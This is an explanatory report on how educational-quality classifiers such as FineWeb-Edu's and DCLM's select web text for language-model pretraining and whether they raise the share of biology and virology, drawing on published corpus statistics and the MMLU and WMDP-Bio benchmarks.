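# How educational-quality filters change the amount of biology and virology in AI training data

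## Background: from web crawl to training data

Educational-quality filters are small programs that score web pages by how well they teach. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these filters over billions of pages and train only on the pages that score well, because the resulting models do better on exams of knowledge and reasoning. The filters may also change the mix of topics in the training text. A page on how cells divide looks more like a textbook than a hotel listing does, so filters that select textbook-like prose could also select more science, including biology. Some biology is dual-use, meaning that it serves medicine and research but could also help someone cause harm.

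### Pretraining and Common Crawl

A language model first learns by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. The text used in this stage, mostly web pages, is called the pretraining corpus. The model learns grammar and facts through the same procedure, so a model that predicts well how a sentence about the liver continues has learned something about the liver. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its largest model, with 405 billion adjustable parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for the previous generation. Later training teaches a model to follow instructions, but its knowledge of the world comes largely from pretraining.

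Many developers end pretraining with annealing (also called midtraining), a short stage on selected high-quality and specialist text. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering dangerous biology, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then annealed them on another 50 billion tokens. The benefit of annealing on specialist text seems to depend on model size. When Meta annealed on practice problems from two mathematics tests, the scores of its 8-billion-parameter model rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, while those of its 405-billion-parameter model barely changed.

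Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of web snapshots that has been running since 2007. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. Common Crawl's November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed data. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the raw files of the June snapshot take up 82.68 tebibytes in compressed form and the text-only files 5.69, so most of what a crawler stores is not prose. Only 479 million of that snapshot's 2.10 billion pages came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so anyone who pools the snapshots will collect many pages repeatedly. These two facts explain much of the processing that comes next.

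### From raw pages to a corpus

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into a training corpus.

The first step is text extraction, which strips menus, scripts and boilerplate from a page's code. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but models perform better when trained on text extracted afresh. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpus, reports a gain of at least 2.5 points in the average score across 22 tests. Rules then remove unwanted pages. Penedo and colleagues blocked adult sites, kept only pages that a language detector scored as English, and removed pages with too much internal repetition. That left about 36 trillion tokens.

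The next step is to remove duplicates. The FineWeb team used MinHash, a technique that turns each document's five-word sequences into 112 short fingerprints, divided into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If the documents share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the probability of such a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% at *s* = 0.75 and about 5% at *s* = 0.5. The method therefore catches near-copies but keeps most pages that are merely similar.

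When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. In one snapshot from 2013, the remaining tenth was worse than the text that had been removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team went back to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately. A cleaning step that looks neutral can change what kind of text a corpus contains, and the team had to train models on both the kept and the removed text to detect this.

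Further rules filter pages by their formatting. One drops documents in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, which favours continuous prose over listings. A quality classifier, which is a small model, then scores each page on how instructive it is, and only high-scoring pages enter the corpus. The table tracks FineWeb's text through these steps. The retention rate is the fraction of the text that a step keeps, calculated here from rounded token counts.

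| Step | Tokens left | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction, language detection, basic rules | 36 trillion | – |
| Removal of duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion | 56% |
| Further rules on punctuation, repetition and short lines | 15 trillion | 75% |
| Classifier for educational value | 1.3 trillion | 9% |

The order of the middle steps differs between developers, but the classifier usually comes last, and in FineWeb it removes a far larger fraction than any earlier step. The final corpus will therefore reflect the kinds of text the classifier scores highly.

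Developers can also choose the mix of subjects on purpose. For Llama 3, Meta built a separate classifier that sorts web pages by the kind of information they contain, and used it to reduce categories that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. The final mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. A quality filter on its own also produces a mix of topics and formats, but nobody sets the proportions. These proportions, including the share of biology, are the filter's implicit mixture.

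### How "textbook quality" became a criterion

Selecting text for its teaching value became prominent with computer code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small programming model, phi-1, at Microsoft Research. They complained that a human student would learn little from the standard collections of code, because many files make no sense without other files, many only set constants or arrange buttons, and the interesting logic is often inside long, badly documented functions. They conjectured that a model, like a student, would learn better from clear, self-contained material.

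"Textbooks Are All You Need" describes a filtering method that has hardly changed since. The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to rate about 100,000 code samples for their educational value to a beginner. They then trained a much cheaper classifier to imitate those ratings and ran it over more than 35 million files, keeping about 6 billion of the original 35 billion tokens. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, a 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.19%, after about 200 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained on the filtered code reached 17.68% in well under half as many training steps.

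That comparison is the part of the paper relevant to filtering. The better-known figure, 50.6% for the full phi-1, comes from a larger model and is due in large part to textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote to train it.

Microsoft soon applied the approach to ordinary prose. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes a version of the next model, phi-1.5, that was trained only on filtered web data and still outperformed existing models of similar size. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes the performance of a model small enough for a phone entirely to its training data, a mixture of "heavily filtered publicly available web data" and synthetic text. For Llama 3, Meta's engineers similarly wrote down their quality requirements, used Llama 2 to judge whether web documents met them, and trained a smaller classifier on those judgments.

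Microsoft and Meta did not release the training data for Phi-3 and Llama 3, so outsiders could not check how filtering had changed the mix of topics. Penedo and colleagues name these models as the precedents for the educational filter they used to build FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus. DCLM, another public corpus, came out the same year and used a different kind of classifier. Most of what researchers know about the side effects of quality filters comes from these two corpora, because anyone can download them.

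Developers still filter web text this way. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes small classifiers trained on about a million ratings by language models. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring every page from 0 to 5 for educational value, as FineWeb-Edu does, and narrowing the selection during training, first to the top 50% of pages and then to the top 35%. Its developers also deliberately sample from clusters of scientific and technical text, which tilts the data towards science on top of any effect of the educational score. The recipe in *IMU-1* (2026) applies FineWeb-Edu's classifier to DCLM's web text, with a minimum score of 2.75 in the first stage of training and 3.2 in the second, so both projects' selection criteria apply to the same pages.

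### Two exams: MMLU and WMDP-Bio

Researchers often use two tests to measure whether any of this changes what a model knows. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, now known as MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing yields about 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on educated guesses.

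Four of the subjects are clearly biological: virology, medical genetics, high school biology and college biology. Several others, such as anatomy and professional medicine, are closely related.

MMLU gives a model at most a handful of worked examples before it answers, so the test mostly measures what the model learned in pretraining. It is much better at detecting knowledge that fits in a sentence than at detecting whether a model can apply that knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state the order of arithmetic operations and still get a calculation wrong. The exam also doesn't test practical laboratory skills.

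Each subject on the exam has at least 100 test questions. With 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so a gap of three or four points between two models on virology alone may well be noise. The exam also leaves the strongest models little room to improve, since the largest Llama 3 model scored 87.3% in 2024, but it remains useful for the small models on which researchers test filters.

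WMDP-Bio is a narrower test. It is the biology part of a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. By their count, it holds 1,520 of the benchmark's 4,157 questions. Openly publishing questions about dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts that are precursors to dangerous knowledge, closely related to it, or components of it. They fall into six topics, most of which concern viruses.

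The proxy might not track what it stands in for. The team could check this with 122 biology questions they had removed from the exam as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after the team tried to erase the relevant knowledge from the models. These results are reassuring, but they cover only two models.

A model that scores low on the exam probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. The model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps, and the exam does not test whether it would give them to a user. Some high scores may also reflect recall of particular papers, because the team wrote many of the questions from open-access articles that were probably in the training data.

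Another problem is that a test-taker who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, as O'Brien and colleagues found. They had trained their own unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the exam, just four points higher. They therefore made two stricter versions. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrected for length, without showing the options together. Results on these versions are more trustworthy than results on the full exam.

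The two exams also overlap, mainly in virology. When Li, Pan and colleagues altered a 7-billion-parameter model to erase hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, its accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. On MMLU, its college biology score hardly changed (65.3% to 64.6%), but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, no better than guessing. Some of that loss may have occurred because the method was imprecise, since the only text used to preserve the model's other knowledge was general Wikipedia material. Because of the overlap, O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of benign biology.

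### The chain of claims

The worry that textbook-style filtering adds to biological risk depends on five claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that quality filters raise the share of biology in the corpus, which means biology has an enrichment factor (its share after filtering divided by its share before) above 1. The second is that this increase extends beyond school-level cell biology and health advice to virology. The third is that a model trained on a larger share of such text learns more of its content. The fourth is that some of this extra knowledge is hazardous, and not just background that any medical student has. The fifth is that a hazard filter, which removes text with dangerous content, cannot remove the hazardous part without losing much of the quality filter's benefit.

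## How the FineWeb-Edu classifier scores educational value

Whether educational filters raise the share of biology in training data depends on what kinds of pages they score highly. FineWeb-Edu is the easiest case to study because its developers at Hugging Face published the prompt, the ratings, the classifier and many of their test models. They released the classifier in 2024, and several projects from 2025 and 2026 still use it or a classifier derived from it.

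### From a prompt to a score

Penedo and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a large language model's ratings of whether a page teaches something, because running the large model over 15 trillion tokens would cost far too much. Microsoft had done the same for code. For FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 random pages from a single snapshot of early 2024 on a scale from 0 to 5.

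Following the prompt, Llama adds a point for each of five criteria that the page meets, justifies the total in up to 100 words and then states it. The team also tried having Llama pick one of several predefined categories, but the additive scale worked best.

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| Second | Some material relevant to education, though it may be superficial, disorganised or mixed with other content |
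| Third | Coherent text, suitable for educational use, that introduces key concepts from school curricula; it may be incomplete or too complex for grade school |
| Fourth | Clear, consistent text that is highly useful for teaching at grade-school level or below, like a textbook chapter with exercises |
| Fifth | Outstanding teaching material for primary or grade school, thorough and easy to follow, with no complex content |

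A hotel listing would score zero on this scale. A shop's page that mixes advertisements with an explanation of what antibiotics do might score one or two, and a well-organized encyclopedia entry on antibiotics might score three.

The small model has two parts. The first is Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an existing model with 110 million parameters that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The second is a linear regression, which computes the score as

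*s* = *w* · *e* + *b*

where *e* is the page's embedding, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The team fitted the regression to 410,000 of Llama's ratings, going through them 20 times, and kept the remaining 50,000 for testing. They froze the embedding model during training, so the regression could use only those differences between pages that the embeddings already captured.

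The filter rounds each page's score to the nearest whole number and keeps pages with a 3 or more, so a page needs an unrounded score only slightly above 2.5. *IMU-1* uses minimum scores of 2.75 and 3.2, which are both stricter than FineWeb-Edu's, even though 2.75 is below 3.

To choose the threshold, Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb at several minimum scores, trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens of each version, and compared the results. A minimum score of 3 gave the best average. It also best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning tests with performance on tests such as HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Hugging Face also released a less strictly filtered version, with 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion.

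Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, less than a tenth of what the team used to train test models. It took so little computing partly because the embedding model reads at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words. The example code that Hugging Face published with the classifier cuts off the rest of a longer page. Some later users work around this limit. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026), for example, splits each text into chunks, scores every chunk and averages the results.

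The cut-off could affect which scientific articles enter the corpus. The filter may keep a long article, including its technical sections, because it opens with a plain introduction, and reject an equally good one because it opens with a list of authors and affiliations.

### How closely the classifier follows Llama

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82% for the classifier at a threshold of 3, treating Llama's ratings as correct. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the fraction of kept pages that Llama rated 3 or higher, and recall (*R*) is the fraction of pages Llama rated 3 or higher that the classifier keeps.

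Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* model card lists every combination of rating and score for 46,867 test pages. Grouping them at the threshold gives these counts.

| | Classifier keeps | Classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's rating is 3 to 5 | 2,679 | 1,660 |
| Llama's rating is 0 to 2 | 834 | 41,694 |

These counts give a precision of 76%, a recall of 62% and an F1 of 68%. The reported 82% is probably an average over both classes, since the F1 for rejected pages is 97% and the mean of 68% and 97% is about 83%. A high F1 for rejected pages is easy to achieve when nine in ten pages should be rejected.

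Most of the errors are on borderline pages. Of the 834 pages that the classifier wrongly keeps, 764 had a score of 2 from Llama. Of the 1,660 that it wrongly rejects, 1,473 had a 3 from Llama and a 2 from the classifier. Still, Llama would have left out about a quarter of the pages that the classifier keeps, and the classifier rejects almost four in ten of the pages that Llama would have kept. If the classifier has a bias of its own toward a subject or a way of writing, it can affect which of these borderline pages are kept.

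The two differ more at the top of the scale. Llama gave 125 of the test pages a 5, while the classifier gave a 5 to three pages in total. A regression trained on few examples of an extreme rating tends to predict something closer to the middle. The classifier still kept 107 of the 125 pages that Llama rated 5, but it gave most of them a 3, so their scores don't distinguish them from pages that are merely adequate.

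### The school-level ceiling

Penedo and colleagues did not want Llama to favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts on arXiv, a large repository of research papers. They therefore told it to concentrate on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. (The prompt itself covers teaching "from primary school to grade school levels", which in American usage is nearly a single level, and never mentions middle school.)

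For anyone worried about biology in training data, the most important design choice in the method is the filter's preference for children's lessons. This seems reassuring at first, because such a filter should select pages on why leaves are green over research articles in microbiology.

FineWeb-Edu's scoring criteria count difficulty against a page only at the fourth and fifth points. The third criterion explicitly allows concepts that are too complex for grade-school students. An advanced page should therefore score at most 3, which is enough to enter the corpus. To earn the third point, a page must still introduce key concepts from school curricula, which many specialised papers won't do. An advanced but explanatory page, such as a university's introduction to the immune system, could pass easily.

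The classifier may also be less strict about difficulty than the prompt. Hugging Face warns that it "might overfit to academic looking content for the higher scores", which is close to the opposite of what the prompt was for. There is some indirect support for this warning. Penedo and colleagues found that the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted the text of research papers better than the one trained on FineWeb, so the prompt's limit on difficulty evidently did not make the corpus useless for learning academic prose.

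The effect of the ceiling should also depend on the minimum score, so two developers can use the same classifier and end up with text of quite different difficulty. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) defines high-quality web text as pages that score 4 or 5. At that level the prompt does penalise advanced material, so this selection should contain less of it than FineWeb-Edu, if the classifier has learned the distinction.

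Developers have kept the ceiling because of benchmark results. For *FinePDFs-Edu*, a 2025 corpus of educational PDF files, Hugging Face's developers tried several prompts and went back to the FineWeb-Edu one, with minimal changes, because it gave the most consistent results. They again observed that graduate-level text "did not correlate well with the benchmarks we track". One of those benchmarks is ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, so models trained on school-level text unsurprisingly do well on it. Nobody designed the ceiling to keep out dangerous knowledge, and the developers had no reason to check whether it does.

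FinePDFs-Edu also shows that what counts as "educational" can change even when the prompt stays nearly the same. PDFs scored much lower than web pages. A minimum score of 3 would have kept only about 2% of them, so the team kept the top 10% instead. By the team's figures, only 5.5% of the PDFs scored at least 2, so nearly half of those kept fell below the minimum for even the looser version of FineWeb-Edu.

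### What the score measures

A page could score high because it teaches well, because it merely sounds like an encyclopedia, or because it covers a subject taught in school. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested the second possibility by changing the style of pages while trying to keep their content the same.

Researchers took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two related classifiers from NVIDIA.

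| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives the last figure for FineWeb-Edu as about 7%, but the results section gives 6%. The 6% is safer to use because it comes from the comparison of all three classifiers, in which the figure above 7% is for one of NVIDIA's. The gap could also arise because the two percentages are shares of different totals. If 6% of all pages newly pass, that is about 6.5% of the pages the filter had rejected, which rounds to 7%.

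The 6% of rewritten pages that got in is close to the 7.5% of ordinary pages that passed in Hugging Face's test set. Rewriting the whole web in this style would therefore add nearly as many new pages as the filter now keeps, less any that the rewriting pushed below the threshold. With a minimum score of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages passed, and about 1% of ordinary pages score that high.

One of their examples, a review of a cup of chocolate and rose tea, scored 0.52. The rewritten version has a heading and calls the reviewer "a user", but it contains nothing more to learn. It scored 2.76, which is enough for FineWeb-Edu and narrowly enough for the first stage of *IMU-1*. A blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a classroom activity about binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed.

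Some of the increase is justified, because the prompt rewards coherence and clear writing, and putting a rambling page in order makes it easier to learn from. The researchers also tested only one style, so any careful rewriting by a language model might raise the score, whether or not the result resembles Wikipedia. They acknowledge that the automatic rewriting must have introduced some errors. These points do not easily account for the tea review.

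Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz then asked whether the problem came from the small classifier or from the ratings it was trained on. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages using the original prompt. On average, their ratings were 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is closely related to the model used for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers conclude that much of the problem comes from the language model rating pages too highly.

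The 0.77-point gap is hard to interpret because the pages were far from typical. The researchers started with pages whose scores had changed most under rewriting, then sampled evenly across Llama's ratings. Llama gives only about 2% of ordinary web pages a 4 or 5, so an even sample greatly overrepresents them. When a noisy rater gives a rare, very high rating, that rating is often too high, and a second rater will tend to score the page lower even if neither is biased. This effect probably accounts for some of the gap.

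If Llama scored every page 0.77 points too high, that would also do little harm. The order of the pages would stay the same, and Penedo and colleagues chose their threshold by training models, so it did not depend on what a score of 3 is supposed to mean. The high scores would change the mix of topics only if Llama overscored some kinds of pages more than others, which the comparison with the students does not test.

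The researchers ran a separate experiment to test the third possibility, that the score depends on subject. They sorted FineWeb pages into 26 domains with a classifier from NVIDIA, took 20,000 pages from each and compared their educational scores. As they expected, science was among the highest-scoring domains. It is the only top-scoring domain they name in the text, and they give no separate result for biology. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26 domains. They conclude that requiring a minimum score of 3 or 4 clearly overrepresents some domains.

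That result may mean that science pages teach more than pages about shopping or sport, as the filter is meant to detect, or that science pages outscore equally instructive pages about other subjects. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing pages from different domains that people had judged equally instructive, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not do. Part of the preference for science is deliberate in any case, because the third point depends on relevance to school curricula, which favors biology over a topic like tea.

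The formula for the score makes it easier to see how these influences combine. Suppose that an embedding were simply the sum of three parts, one for a page's subject, one for its style and one for how well it explains things. Real embeddings are not so tidy, but under this assumption the score becomes

*s* = *w* · *e*(subject) + *w* · *e*(style) + *w* · *e*(teaching) + *b*

A page that is weak in one respect can then make up for it in another. The tea review gained 2.24 points, mostly through the style term. A dry page on cell biology that explains little might pass because its subject and style score well, while a clear explanation of a board game might fail. Subject is probably easy for the regression to detect, because embedding models are built largely to place texts on similar subjects close together.

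Later research found that a single educational score misses other useful qualities. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) examined samples at different educational scores. Most of the low-scoring pages were poor, but a noticeable number contained useful information that was not written as teaching. They therefore trained three classifiers for their German corpus, to score coherence, information value and educational quality. The information filter, meant to keep text such as technical reports and specialist documentation, kept 43.5 million of 496 million documents. The educational filter kept 30.2 million, so at least 13 million documents that passed the information filter failed the educational one. Only 24.5 million passed all three filters.

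Much technical biology writing records results for people who already know the field. An educational filter may well drop that kind of text and keep explanations of the same subject, so a larger share of biology doesn't necessarily mean more specialist detail.

None of the five criteria covers factual accuracy either. Llama may give lower scores to pages with errors it detects, but the small classifier cannot look anything up, so it probably cannot detect a wrong number in an otherwise clear paragraph. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) point out that a page can be engaging but inaccurate, or accurate but badly ordered. They train a model to score such qualities separately, including factual accuracy, engagement, structure and suitability for different ages. They apply it to text from FineWeb-Edu, on the grounds that pages which all count as educational still differ in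 these ways.

### Where the score is still in use

The most direct form of reuse is to train on FineWeb-Edu. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian model pretrained in three stages of 600 billion, 1.5 trillion and 400 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu made up 52%, 48% and 21% of these stages, respectively, so one small classifier selected about 1.1 trillion of the model's pretraining tokens, or 45% of the total.

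Others run the original classifier on new text. *IMU-1* applies it to synthetic textbooks and web pages, with lower minimum scores of 2.0 and 2.3. Rewriting text in an encyclopedic style can raise its score substantially, so a synthetic text and an ordinary web page with the same score may not be equally instructive. Niklaus and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, still used the 2024 classifier to separate good web text from bad when they studied ways of rewriting web text. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* uses the classifier as one of its standard baselines.

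NVIDIA's classifiers are closely related to FineWeb-Edu's. NVIDIA's software documentation page *classifiers.fineweb_edu* covers both the original classifier and the Mixtral version, which NVIDIA trained on the same sample of pages with new ratings. The company used its versions to build Nemotron-CC, a large web corpus sorted by quality. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model whose web data was divided into five groups based on Nemotron-CC's quality levels, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose annealing data included Nemotron-CC's high-quality text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting raised the average scores of NVIDIA's two classifiers more than FineWeb-Edu's, so new ratings did not remove the sensitivity to style.

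For other languages, developers have mostly kept the prompt and replaced the models. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) translates the prompt, uses GPT-4o for the rating and trains a new classifier, because the original had learned only from English pages. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) adapts the prompt for Hindi and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) adapts it for Portuguese, and both keep the grade-school ceiling. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, however, the fourth level goes up to *ensino fundamental*, the Brazilian school stage that lasts until about age 14, so it includes the middle-school years that the English prompt left out.

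Developers can easily change the educational level that such a classifier targets. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) uses a related five-point classifier for mathematics that checks for reasoning at middle- and high-school level, and *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) rewrites the criteria with medical students and practising clinicians as the intended readers.

A few projects no longer rely on the score alone. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) scores pages on FineWeb-Edu's scale but also labels each page's topic, format and education level, from preschool to postgraduate. Developers can use these labels to see how much advanced science passes a given minimum score, and to change that amount without changing the minimum.

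## How the DCLM classifier differs

FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts how a language model would rate a page on how well it teaches. Li and colleagues instead trained the classifier for DCLM, the other influential public corpus, to tell answers to questions apart from ordinary web pages, and they kept the pages that most resembled answers. The two filters mostly select different pages. The DCLM corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, about three times as many as FineWeb-Edu.

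### One weight per word

DCLM's classifier runs on fastText, a program for sorting texts into categories that Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*. The program stores a list of numbers for every word, averages the lists for all the words in a text, and feeds the average to a linear classifier. Averaging discards word order, so fastText can also store a list for each pair of neighbouring words. These pairs help it distinguish "not safe" from "safe", but they are too short to capture an argument. On an ordinary processor, fastText trained on more than a billion words in under ten minutes.

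A proof in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) makes such a classifier easier to picture. Any fastText classifier with *N* categories has an exact equivalent in which each word carries only *N* numbers. DCLM's classifier has two categories, and only the difference between a word's two numbers affects the result, so each word or word pair in effect has a single weight. The score is then

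*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*))

where *p* is the estimated probability that the text belongs with the answers, and *m* is the average weight of all the words and word pairs on the page.

Because *m* is an average, a single word has little effect on it when the page is long. On a page with 1,000 words and word pairs, one "Why" contributes a thousandth of its weight. DCLM's classifier uses the whole page, whereas FineWeb-Edu's uses only the first few hundred words. A long scientific article with a plain introduction and a technical body may therefore pass FineWeb-Edu's filter and fail DCLM's.

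### Answers as the standard of quality

Li and colleagues trained fastText on 400,000 examples, half good text and half ordinary web text. Of the good examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training chatbots. The rest came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example joins a question to its highest-scoring answer. The team required at least three comments under the question and a score of at least 5 for the answer.

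The 200,000 ordinary examples were random pages from the team's reproduction of RefinedWeb, a web corpus that has already gone through rule-based cleaning. Nobody had judged these pages to be bad. They presumably include some excellent encyclopedia entries and science lessons, all with the negative label. With equal numbers of examples on both sides, an ideal classifier's score would satisfy

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (frequency of such text among the answers) / (frequency of such text among the web pages)

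A well-written page can therefore score low, if its kind of writing is more common on the web than in the answers.

The most influential words in the classifier fit this account. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists "Why", "Answer:", "Question:", "Describe" and "assistant." among them, all of which could appear in text on any subject. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples that gave some pages unexpectedly high or low scores. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat news articles, and other text outside the question-and-answer format, as low quality.

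A page's subject can still affect its score indirectly. If people on ELI5 ask about the body more often than ordinary web pages discuss it, words such as "cells" will have positive weights. This would raise the scores of pages about the biology that laypeople are curious about, but have little effect on pages that use specialist vocabulary.

The team tested other sources of good examples and other retention rates by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens of each filtered corpus. The scores below are averages over 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

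| Good examples | Pages kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | top 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | top 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | top 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2 | top 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | top 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | top 10% | 34.7 |

A matching run without a classifier scored 38.3, higher than the runs that used any of the three conventional choices of good examples. Wikipedia would probably have tilted the filter towards encyclopedic writing, including reference text on science. The team wanted its question-and-answer examples to cover a wide range of topics, and chose them because of these benchmark results.

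Word pairs raised the score only from 40.0 to 41.0. The team could not study how much results vary between identical runs, so this one-point difference may be noise. The gap of more than five points between answers and Wikipedia is less likely to be noise.

The DCLM classifier doesn't closely follow people's views of quality. Sixteen AI students and professors judged whether 499 random pages were useful for training. The filter that best matched their judgments, a language model asked whether a page was suitable, ranked a useful page above a useless one about 82% of the time. The best and worst fastText filters both did so about 73% of the time. Yet training on pages chosen by several of the fastText filters produced better models than training on pages chosen by the language model. DCLM defined quality by benchmark scores, and the pages that raised those scores most were ones that resembled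 answers.

### One paragraph, three ways

An invented paragraph about why cut apples turn brown shows how the two classifiers could treat the same biology differently.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Cutting an apple lets oxygen reach an enzyme in its cells, and the reaction turns the flesh brown. Exercise: coat one slice in lemon juice, leave another plain, and compare them after an hour. |
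| Forum answer | Why do apples go brown when you cut them? Basically, the knife breaks open tiny cells, and the stuff inside mixes with air. It's a bit like rust. Lemon juice helps because the acid stops the enzyme from doing its job. |
| Journal abstract | We stored fresh-cut slices of three apple cultivars at 4 °C and measured polyphenol oxidase activity for 72 hours. Browning increased with enzyme activity in all cultivars. Ascorbic acid reduced both. |

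The following is reasoning from how the classifiers work, not a measurement; nobody ran either classifier on these texts.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier should score the lesson highest, because it introduces and defines a concept from school science and sets an exercise, all features mentioned in the rating prompt. The forum answer covers the same concept loosely and would probably score near the threshold. A newcomer would learn nothing from the abstract, so Llama would probably rate it low. The small classifier might score it higher, because Hugging Face warns that it may overrate academic-looking text.

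DCLM's classifier would probably score the forum answer highest, because "why do", "basically", "it's a bit like" and "because" are typical of someone explaining something to a stranger. The lesson might also score well, since "Exercise:" and "compare them" resemble the instructions in OpenHermes, but its definitions read more like a web encyclopedia. The abstract has few words that would raise its score. Words like "cultivars" are rare in both sets of training examples, so their weights are probably small or unreliable, and a page needs clearly positive evidence to reach the top 10%. But the abstract also lacks the vocabulary of shops and sports reports, so it should at least score higher than those.

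The two classifiers also differ in how much a text's subject affects its score. If the forum answer instead explained why engine oil turns black, it would keep most of its answer-like phrases, so its DCLM score might hardly change. Its educational score would probably fall, because engine oil is not a standard school topic.

### How little the selections overlap

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) ran both classifiers over a 2021 Common Crawl snapshot and counted the pages each labelled as high quality.

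| Selected by | Pages | Share of all selected pages |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1.15 million | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's only | 4.02 million | 35.4% |
| DCLM's only | 6.18 million | 54.4% |

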